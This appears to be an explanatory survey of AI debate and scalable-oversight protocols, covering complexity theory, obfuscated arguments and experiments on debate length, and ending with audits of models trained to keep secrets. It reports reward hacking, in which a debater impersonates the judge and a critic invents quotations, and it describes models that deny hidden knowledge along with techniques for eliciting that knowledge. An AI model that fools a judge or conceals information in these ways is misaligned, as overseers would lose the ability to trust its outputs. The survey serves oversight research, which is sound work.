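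Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE does not hold in general once a computation can consult an oracle. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, raises the same problem for human judgement. Fortnow and Gasarch report a recent oracle construction under which some problems that a quantum computer solves efficiently have no interactive proof.

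For example, suppose an agent claims that the reviewer would accept all 1,048,576 settings of 20 switches. The developer's protocol must accept this claim at least two-thirds of the time when it is true and at most one-third of the time when it is false. If the reviewer would reject exactly one setting, a lying agent can answer every question as an honest agent would if the reviewer accepted every setting. The developer sees no difference unless she asks the reviewer about that one setting. To meet both limits whichever setting is rejected, she must ask the reviewer about at least a third of the settings, or roughly 350,000. More rounds of questioning the agent don't reduce that number.

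She could replace the reviewer with a trained model whose calculations are fully known. The claim would then be about an explicit computation, and interactive proofs could apply to it in principle. But the proofs would establish only the model's verdicts, and the reviewer might disagree with those verdicts.

The difficulty is also one-sided. An agent that wants to show that the reviewer would reject some setting can name it, and one consultation is enough to confirm the rejection. A single agent that wants to hide the setting has no reason to name it, but an opponent would, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues make two provers compete.

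## Debate in theory: how many turns and how much reading

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a set limit. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, and that system wins while the other loses. Once the systems have trained on enough of these debates, a user can take an opening answer and skip the debate.

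In Irving and colleagues' example about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would side with Bob. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the judge would side with her. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge would switch back. The judge could have felt sure after any of these turns, so feeling sure is a poor reason to stop. Their debates continue until the debater due to speak sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns.

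### How one line of argument can stand for all of them

If every statement had ten plausible replies, there would be a million possible six-turn debates, and the judge hears only one. One is enough if both debaters argue as well as possible. The last speaker picks the statement that helps their side most, so none of the other nine would have done better. The previous speaker anticipated that choice when making their own, and so on back to the opening answers. If Alice beats the best replies Bob could make, she would also have beaten the rest. Similarly, the best move in Go depends on an enormous tree of continuations, but one game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree, and a beginner can count the final score.

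Each debater must keep to one line of argument. If Alice had answered "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska.

The argument fails if Bob misses his only good reply, since his loss then shows only that he is the weaker debater. The debaters also need something to show the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Likewise, if a coding agent has deleted a log that no one else read, an opponent can't prove what was in it, however many turns they have. Debate therefore suits knowledge that the judge lacks but both debaters have or can work out.

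### What each extra turn adds

Irving and colleagues measure the value of a turn by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. The examples below assume that one test run of the software is quick.

| Turns | Class | What the judge can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | Questions she can answer alone | Does this input crash the parser? |
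| 1 | NP | Questions where she can check the evidence for a "yes" | Does any input crash the parser? |
| 2 | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Whether some choice survives every reply | Is there a configuration that no input can crash? |
| 3 | Third level | Whether some choice leaves an answer to every reply | Is there a configuration in which the server can handle every request? |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | Anything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limit on moves? |

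In the two-turn example, Alice names a parser configuration and Bob names an input that he says will crash the parser. The judge runs the parser once. If a safe configuration exists, Alice can name it and Bob has no winning reply.

In general, n turns reach the n-th level of the hierarchy. Questioning one informant for any fixed number of rounds reaches only a low level, so debate appears to gain more from each exchange. As with questioning, though, nobody has proved this, and the hierarchy would collapse if P = NP.

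### Twenty rounds of halving

Many turns can reduce a large dispute to a very small one. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576), of which there are 82,025. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026, with 43,390 in the lower half of the range and 38,636 in the upper half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Bob says the count for the upper half is wrong, Alice splits it into counts for two smaller ranges, and Bob again says which one is wrong. After 20 such rounds they are down to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

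The same method works for a long computation. Alice states what is in the computer's memory halfway through, and Bob says whether the error comes before or after that point. They repeat this until only one step is left for the judge to check.

### Two turns and 23 bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits a judge must read to decide it correctly, under rules that let the honest debater always win. The count includes bits read from the question's data and from the transcript, and the transcript can be any length.

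A circuit is a computation made of gates that each turn two bits into one. For example, Alice might say that a circuit with 2²⁰ gates outputs 0, while Bob says it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, which takes 1,048,576 bits.
2. Bob names one gate whose value, he says, doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the output gate, he names that gate instead. A gate's number takes 20 bits.
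3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then Alice's value for that gate and her values for its two inputs. That makes 23 bits.

If Bob points to an AND gate where Alice has written inputs of 1 and 1 but an output of 0, the judge can see the mistake without knowing anything about the rest of the circuit.

Bob can't win if the true output is 0 and Alice is honest, because every value follows from its inputs and the last one is 0. If the true output is 1, Bob can always win. If Alice writes 1 for the output gate, Bob points to it. If she writes 0, at least one of her values is false. The first false value in the order of computation has correct inputs, so it contradicts them, and Bob points to it.

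With this technique, called cross-examination, the judge provably never has to read more than log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. Doubling the circuit adds a million bits to Alice's speech but only one bit to the judge's reading. The debate takes two turns, or one round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the debaters alternate single bits, so by their count it would take more than a million rounds, with most of Bob's bits ignored.

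The 23 bits don't include the circuit diagram, which the judge knows in advance. A person who had to look up which two gates feed the disputed gate would have to read two more 20-bit numbers.

Halving is better if the debaters need to keep their writing short. If the later steps never depend on more than 64 bits of earlier results, Alice sends 64 bits in each round and Bob sends one, so 20 rounds produce about 1,300 bits instead of a million.

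A third method suits a shallow circuit made of AND and OR gates. Suppose Alice says an AND gate outputs 0 and Bob says it outputs 1. If Alice is right, at least one of the gate's inputs is 0, so she points to one. If that input comes from an OR gate, she is right only if both of that gate's inputs are 0, so Bob points to one he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original data, which the judge reads. The number of turns is the circuit's depth, the longest path from data to output.

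| Method | Turns | Bits written | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | 2 | 1,048,596 | 23 |
| Halving, with 64 bits of memory | 40 | 1,300 | up to 1,300 |
| Pointing down a balanced tree of AND and OR gates | 20 | 20 | 21 |

A balanced tree with about a million gates is only 20 gates deep. If the same gates formed one long chain, pointing would take about a million turns, while cross-examination would still take two.

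### The least a judge can read

For the balanced tree, 21 bits is the minimum the judge needs to read. Like any plan of ℓ yes-or-no questions, a plan for reading ℓ bits includes fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all its branches. If the answer can depend on any of n data bits, the plan has to include all n, so ℓ must be more than log₂ n. The tree has 2²⁰ data bits, so 20 bits are too few.

Letting the judge make random choices hardly reduces how much she must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomised judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits, or 17 here. For each data bit, they take two sets of data that differ only in that bit and have different answers. They then construct a transcript that fits both, with Alice honest in one case and Bob in the other, so the judge can tell the cases apart only by reading that bit.

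Their main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the question's length but not on its content.

The proof that O(log n) bits are enough starts with an ordinary debate of polynomially many turns. The judge would normally run a program on the transcript, but here Alice writes out that program's computation and Bob names one faulty gate. For the converse, a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions, so the debaters can leave out any round she would never look at. The debate therefore needs at most 2^ℓ rounds of one bit from each side, which is polynomial when ℓ is O(log n).

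Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on how much the judge reads depends on the size of the judge's program. For a million-bit question, the bound is 63 bits if the program needs n³ gates, so their figure of around 20 queries, however complex the problem, is too optimistic in general. The theorem also doesn't reduce the number of turns. Cross-examination in two turns would need a circuit for the whole problem, and for some problems in PSPACE the smallest circuit may have around 2^n gates. The judge would then read about n bits, as many as in the whole question.

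*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) shows that a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE while reading only a fixed number of bits of the debate, chosen using O(log n) coin flips. The debaters write in an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many positions. The judge is always right when the answer is yes, and wrong with at most a fixed probability when it is no. This doesn't conflict with the log n lower bound, because the fixed number doesn't include what she reads of the question's data. The proof also relies on the PCP theorem about checking encoded proofs, which, like IP = PSPACE, does not hold in general when a computation consults human judgement.

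### Questioning two opponents in private

In a refereed game, the referee questions two opponents separately, and neither sees the other's questions or answers. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, credits Feige and Kilian with proving that a referee who asks each opponent one question and gets one answer from each can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Public debate with a fixed number of turns can't decide every problem in PSPACE unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

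Feige and Kilian proved that with polynomially many rounds, these games can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Koller and Megiddo proved that the games can settle no others. EXP is known to be larger than P, so private questioning over many rounds adds power.

No exact complexity class was known for two rounds. In *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (2004), Gutoski and Watrous wrote that a fixed number of rounds might give PSPACE, EXP or something in between, and Gutoski still called the question open in 2010. (The 2004 paper counts a question and its answer as one turn, while Gutoski's 2010 work counts them as two.) A second private round might therefore add no power, or as much as polynomially many rounds would.

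An overseer can question AI systems privately by running separate copies of a model, or by removing earlier messages before asking a new question. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to make it harder for a debater to lie consistently. They credit Barnes and Christiano with showing that, when debaters have unlimited computing power, such questioning extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time.

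### When neither debater can find the flaw

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can take advantage of that. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If he guesses a range, she divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claims again. With factors of 300 digits, he would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

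Alice's case is an obfuscated argument, an argument with a flaw that neither its author nor an honest opponent can feasibly locate. Extra rounds don't help Bob, because each one requires him to guess again. His quick test doesn't help either, because this kind of debate only lets him choose which of Alice's claims to dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments had already appeared in experiments by Beth Barnes.

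### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. Bob checks the steps and names a faulty one. The debate ends after one round, with the human judging only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T computing time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

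This only works if a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to explain every piece of the code and answer any plausible criticism in advance.

People also disagree about individual steps. A second version of the protocol therefore has Alice predict, for each step, the share of human raters who would say yes. In one example, Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes her prediction, raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to what she predicted. If he doesn't, the debaters settle the step with a random draw weighted by her prediction. Each debater supplies part of the random number, so neither can control the draw. This version takes one round per step, up to T rounds in all.

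The number of judgements grows as K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the raters. If every rater probability shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. K can be as large as about T, and once it exceeds the square root of T, the bound no longer guarantees fewer judgements than judging every step. The constant factor is also impractically large. At K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter proof might reduce that number.

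### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, doesn't require a complete written argument. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and they continue with that sub-claim. After d rounds, the human judges the last sub-claim.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice earns points only by correctly predicting the direction of his errors, which she can't do reliably without knowing where the flaw is.

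An honest Alice needs to know the answers to her sub-claims, and her argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false. Without stability, a dishonest Bob could be badly wrong about the main claim but only slightly wrong about each sub-claim, so Alice would have little to expose.

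An unstable argument can lose even if it is true and Alice knows it. The protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

The proven limit on Bob's computing has a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. This factor is about a billion with ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁸ with 97. Arguments with a lot of overlapping evidence tend to be the most stable, but the limit proven for them is too large to be useful to a real debater.

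### Checking a random line of evidence

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, avoids that problem. Its main example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 97 papers and Alice says that 64 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 48 do, so she is wrong about at least 16 of her 64. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he can pick one of the 64 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error.

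Alice then supports her claim about that paper with further sub-claims, and Bob picks again. After d rounds the human judges one final claim. If the chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1 in ρ at each level, the human catches a lie in each run with probability at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least 1 in 64, so 293 runs give at least a 99% chance of catching a lie. Checking every final claim would take 97³, or 912,673, judgements. Separate copies of the debaters can do the runs in parallel, so they still take only as long as three rounds.

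If Alice had said only 49 of the 97 papers supported her, one wrong paper would change the result. Bob could show that her argument is too sensitive, and she would lose at once. Her argument about the prime number would lose for the same reason, since it needs every range to be free of factors. A correct mathematical proof may also need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check such proofs and keeping prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

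This protocol protects against lies on every question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that the number of runs can't be reduced much. In this example, if each level has ρ = 4 and all the final claims are different, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 judgements.

That lower bound is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human judgement, because the bound counts Bob's consultations of human judgement as well as the judge's, and doubly-efficient debate lets Bob predict what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate would need one judgement here too, but Alice would have to write out all 912,673 final claims. If Bob's predictions are good, he could also go through the 293 runs himself and show the human only a final claim that he expects her to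 reject.

| Protocol | Rounds | Human judgements | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | log T | 1 | Bob can tell which half is wrong |
| Doubly-efficient | 1 | 1 | A complete written argument, with no disagreement among judges |
| Doubly-efficient with varied raters | Up to T | On the order of K² | A complete argument and a small K |
| Prover-estimator | d | 1 per debate, with about ρ^d debates for a useful training signal | A stable argument whose sub-claims Alice can answer |
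| Random line of evidence | d | 1 per run, with about ρ^d log n runs | A stable argument whose sub-claims Alice can answer |

### If the judge is wrong about a single step

These protocols bring one small question to the judge and assume that she, or the typical rater, answers it correctly. A judge who is wrong about only one step in a thousand can still decide a debate wrongly, because the debaters choose the step. A dishonest Bob can point to a correct step that she will call false, and a dishonest Alice can put her only error where the judge won't notice it.

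Suppose an argument has 2²⁰ steps and the judge has the same independent chance of being wrong about each. For at least a 50% chance that no step would fool her, her error rate must be below about 1 in 1.5 million.

Asking more people helps with careless mistakes but not shared ones. If 80% of raters would approve a false step, the version of doubly-efficient debate with varied raters treats 80% as the correct approval rate. Its verdict matches the one people would reach by checking the whole argument, so it includes any mistakes they share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still work if the judge is wrong about some fixed set of questions.

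Stable arguments are harder to exploit. In the example with 97 papers, if Alice lies, at least 1 in 64 of the lines Bob might pick end in a false claim. She is safe only if the judge is wrong about all of those claims, whereas in cross-examination she needs the judge to get only one step wrong.

An honest Alice can still lose if a dishonest Bob steers the debate towards a claim that the judge gets wrong. Replacing Bob's choice with a trusted random draw would prevent this steering. If the judge is wrong about one final claim in a thousand, an honest Alice would then lose about one run in a thousand. A lying Alice who couldn't predict the judge's mistakes would lose at least about one in 64, so the overseer could tell them apart by counting losses over many runs. This calculation is rough and unproven, and it fails if the liar can predict the judge's mistakes well enough to build her case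 from them.

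## Experiments on adding turns to a debate

In theory, each extra turn lets a judge settle harder questions. In most experiments so far, the first criticism of an answer has helped a lot, while later turns have added little or done harm. The clearest exceptions are studies where debaters had trained to please a judge or researchers had picked the answers the judge liked best.

The first trials used human debaters and human judges. Kenton and colleagues report that Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried one-turn and two-turn debates about long reading passages, and that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

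Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with AI debaters. Each question was about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which a judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. After three rounds, AI judges chose correctly in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, and human judges in 88% and 78%.

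They then ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with both debaters speaking at the same time in each round. AI judges did best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate as the debates went on, but a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became significantly less accurate after the second round.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater defending the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the rounds continue. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated individual arguments in their study, those for the wrong answer did worse in later rounds and those for the right answer did better. A shortage of new evidence may be a better explanation. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Repeating old quotations was also a common problem, and it gives the judge more to read without adding information.

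In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, partly because consultants with the wrong answer became less convincing. Khan and colleagues guess that judges who keep asking questions become less inclined to go along with the consultant. But each extra round added both a question and a speech, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Consultancy also starts at a disadvantage to debate, where an opponent who has read the story can quote evidence that the other side is hiding. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it.

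The six-round trial used only AI judges, so it is weak evidence about human judges. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. Nobody tested whether extra rounds would have improved their judgments.

### One good objection

Khan's judges couldn't see the story, so a debate could help them just by quoting it. Elasky and colleagues let their judges see the whole problem and the proposed solution. A proposer solved the problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. In each of five pairings, the judge was weaker than the debaters, as when Claude Opus 4.5 judged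 Opus 4.6.

The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. Hearing a debate, rather than only the proposer's defense of its solution, raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairings, though one of those gains fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference in the other two pairings.

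Then they removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge with the solution and the critic's opening message. In the three pairings where debate had helped, the verdict stayed the same in 94–99% of cases and the score did not measurably change.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of this. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case. With three nodes the sum must be at least 5, but the program would accept a request for 3. The judge checked the arithmetic and rejected the program, and no honest rebuttal could have changed that.

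In one of the pairings where debate failed, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, wrongly recorded in it that the program had a special case for 0, and confidently dismissed the objection.

This was typical of the two failing pairings. When their judges reached a correct verdict, they had done their own checking 61–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–53% of the time with one. Rebuttals raised the share from 16% to 31% in one pairing and from 25% to 53% in the other, but the judges' scores didn't improve. These percentages are rough because they come from small samples of transcripts.

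Elasky and colleagues trained no models, so they couldn't test whether rebuttals help during training. They also chose tasks where a single counterexample can prove a solution wrong, which favours short debates.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a more gradual curve on a less clear-cut task. It used debates to help an AI judge decide whether chatbot responses were safe, and measured agreement with reference labels by κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

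| Rounds of debate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round provides about three-quarters of the peak gain. The second and third add a little, and the small decline after that could be noise.

### When the answers adapt to the judge

Reinforcement learning trains a model to give highly rewarded answers more often. If the reward comes from a judge who makes mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them instead of solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A debate turn that adds nothing when the judge evaluates an ordinary answer might still matter when the judge's decisions are used to train the model.

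*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports early evidence that an opponent helps the judge. AI judges answered reading comprehension questions more accurately when debaters had been trained to win debates. Their accuracy did not improve when consultants, who argue without an opponent, had been trained to persuade them.

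In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated the pressure of training without training a model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. This produced more than 52,000 pieces of text and cost about $500 per problem. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, scored them. The researchers then calculated how accurate the proposer would be if it drew several solutions and submitted the one the judge scored highest, with more draws putting more pressure on the judge.

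On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the judge accept more of them, while fewer were correct. Also showing the judge a critique removed this overfitting, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, and the rebuttal helped again. On proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, the critique reduced overfitting, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept a proof.

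Longer debates also use more compute, so the team gave the proposer extra thinking equal in length to the longest debate. Debate still did better than extra thinking on the programming problems and the puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on Lean.

Arcadia Alignment ran the main analysis on only 28 problems, and could not tell whether choosing the most damaging critiques, rather than ordinary ones, made a small difference. Another 30 randomly chosen problems showed similar trends. Selection also can't reveal a trick a model would learn on one problem and reuse on the next, because selection only involves answers the model already gives.

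Kenton and colleagues trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The model played two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice wrote a solution, and the judge saw either the solution alone, the solution with Bob's critique, or the solution with Bob's critique and Alice's reply. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the remaining share.

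Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising as her accuracy fell. With Bob's critique, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

In preliminary experiments, Alice's reply brought no further advantage with this judge, because the critique already kept the judge accurate and the reply had little to correct. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, each extra turn helped, and all three turns trained Alice to nearly the accuracy that the standard judge had achieved with two.

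The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy results. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. When Alice could reply, she used bold type, capitals and accusations of her own, though the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues mostly accept such behaviour because they keep only Alice's first turn after training. But when Bob could write as much as he liked, these tactics won him almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left him less room to explain a subtle error.

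Kenton and colleagues summarise a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). The critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, but the solutions still became more accurate. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. A debate can evidently train a better solver while its judge gets worse, so an overseer who wants to rely on the judge's verdicts has to measure their accuracy separately.

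The two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about whether the critic must learn too. Arcadia Alignment found ordinary critiques sufficient, but in preliminary trials Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than no critic. This may be because long training gives Alice far more opportunity to find a fixed critic's weaknesses than choosing among a few solutions does. Kenton and colleagues scored only final answers in mathematics, so they could not detect whether extra turns improve the reasoning behind an answer or help with questions of judgement. They also tested no more than three turns.

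### Discussion without a judge

Many researchers use "debate" to mean a cooperative exercise in which several AI agents answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own, and vote.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that such discussion leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged, however many rounds it lasts. In their model, each agent works like an urn of balls. Suppose each of five agents starts with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. It then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five are right, which gives it six right balls out of ten, or 60% again. If four are right, its accuracy rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. This makes its accuracy a martingale, a quantity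 that can move either way but stays the same on average.

The improvement in accuracy comes from the vote. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. In this example, the majority is right 66.7% of the time if the agents discuss for one round before voting, because discussion moves their answers in the same direction and they correct fewer of each other's mistakes.

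Choi and colleagues tested two small models with five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy, with a vote at the end of each discussion.

| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

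Arithmetic accounts for much of the Qwen result. Voting alone got 99% of the arithmetic questions right, compared with 67% after five rounds of discussion. With arithmetic excluded, voting alone and two rounds of discussion both score about 73%, and five rounds still score about two points lower. These models are also much weaker than current ones.

The theorem assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as its neighbours are on average, and that all answers count equally. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a result by Hu and colleagues, in which accuracy rises if at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than the alternatives. The paper's system therefore consults other agents only when the first seems unsure, and uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.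 *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting answers by confidence also makes discussion helpful on average, provided confident agents are right more often.

Tests of longer discussions give mixed results. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models discussed questions for one to five rounds and did best after one, with 79.7% accuracy. In longer discussions, one of the models sometimes got stuck in a loop. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that three agents speaking in sequence about graduate-level science questions did better with more rounds, with most of the improvement between the first and fourth. This was a 50-question pilot to choose a length for the main experiment.

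Discussion usually increases agreement faster than accuracy. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a panel of AI judges checking candidate answers. With six judges, the panel was unanimous on 55.4% of candidates before discussion, 95.3% after one round and 99.3% by the end. Accuracy barely changed, and every wrong decision became unanimous. Most of the convergence didn't depend on the judges' arguments. Asking them to reconsider without seeing each other's votes produced 79.6% of the first-round increase in unanimity, and showing them the votes without reasons produced 91.5%. An overseer who uses such a panel should record the votes before discussion, because a split vote is a warning sign and discussion will probably remove it.

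### Why later turns often add so little

One explanation is that the useful information fits in a single message. This is consistent with the tree-building program, where one counterexample settled the matter. If so, more rounds should help when the information is too scattered for one message. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) creates that situation by giving each agent its own documents and letting it share only one per round. Even then, extra rounds help only if the agents use them to share what the others lack. As the title indicates, groups gain less when agents keep their disagreements to themselves.

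*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses an even harder problem, where the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option and only the private facts together point to the right one. Psychologists have long given human groups such problems, and a review of those studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spend much more time on facts everybody has than on facts only one member knows. *Consilience* concludes that adding agents or rounds doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

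Another possible cause is that judges don't check what they hear. This could explain the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, but not the other three, where rebuttals made no difference even though judges checked the critic's claims in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed.

The remaining possibility is that later turns matter only when the debaters are under pressure to please the judge. The studies that tested a reply to the critic partly support this.

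| Study | Pressure to please the judge | Judge's reasoning | Effect of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Written out | None measurable |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among solutions | None, a one-token verdict | Helped on code and puzzles, hurt on Lean |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Training | Written out | None in preliminary tests |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Training | Under fifty words | Helped |

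Pressure alone was not enough to make the reply useful, since it added nothing for Kenton and colleagues' standard judge. Where the reply did help, the judge had little or no room to reason, so the reply may have supplied some of the reasoning. Weak judges don't always benefit, though. Lean is an exception, and so is GPT-3.5-Turbo, which got worse as Khan and colleagues' debates grew longer. Nobody has yet varied both the pressure and the judge's room to reason on the same tasks. Repeating Elasky and colleagues' comparison with judges limited to fifty words would be an easy first step.

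## Experiments with repeated questioning of AI systems

An overseer often has no rival debater to expose what a model is hiding, so she must rely on her own questions. To measure how well questioning works, researchers train a model to keep a secret and deny having it, then test whether an auditor can discover the secret. So far, auditors have done best by trying many different prompts in separate conversations. It is much less clear whether a longer conversation helps.

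### One exchange with a model that keeps a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep secrets. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing the instruction. The third answers personal questions as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

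The auditor was a smaller AI model, and the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. In each trial it saw one exchange with the secret-keeper, sometimes with extra evidence from a special technique. It then had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

The model often refused when asked for the secret outright, which gave the auditor no information. The researchers got much better results by writing the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and letting it continue, or by having it write the user's next message. With these techniques, the auditor's success rate was over 90% for the instruction and the gender, though a blind guess at the gender would be right half the time. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Results improved when the researchers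 also asked for it in another language.

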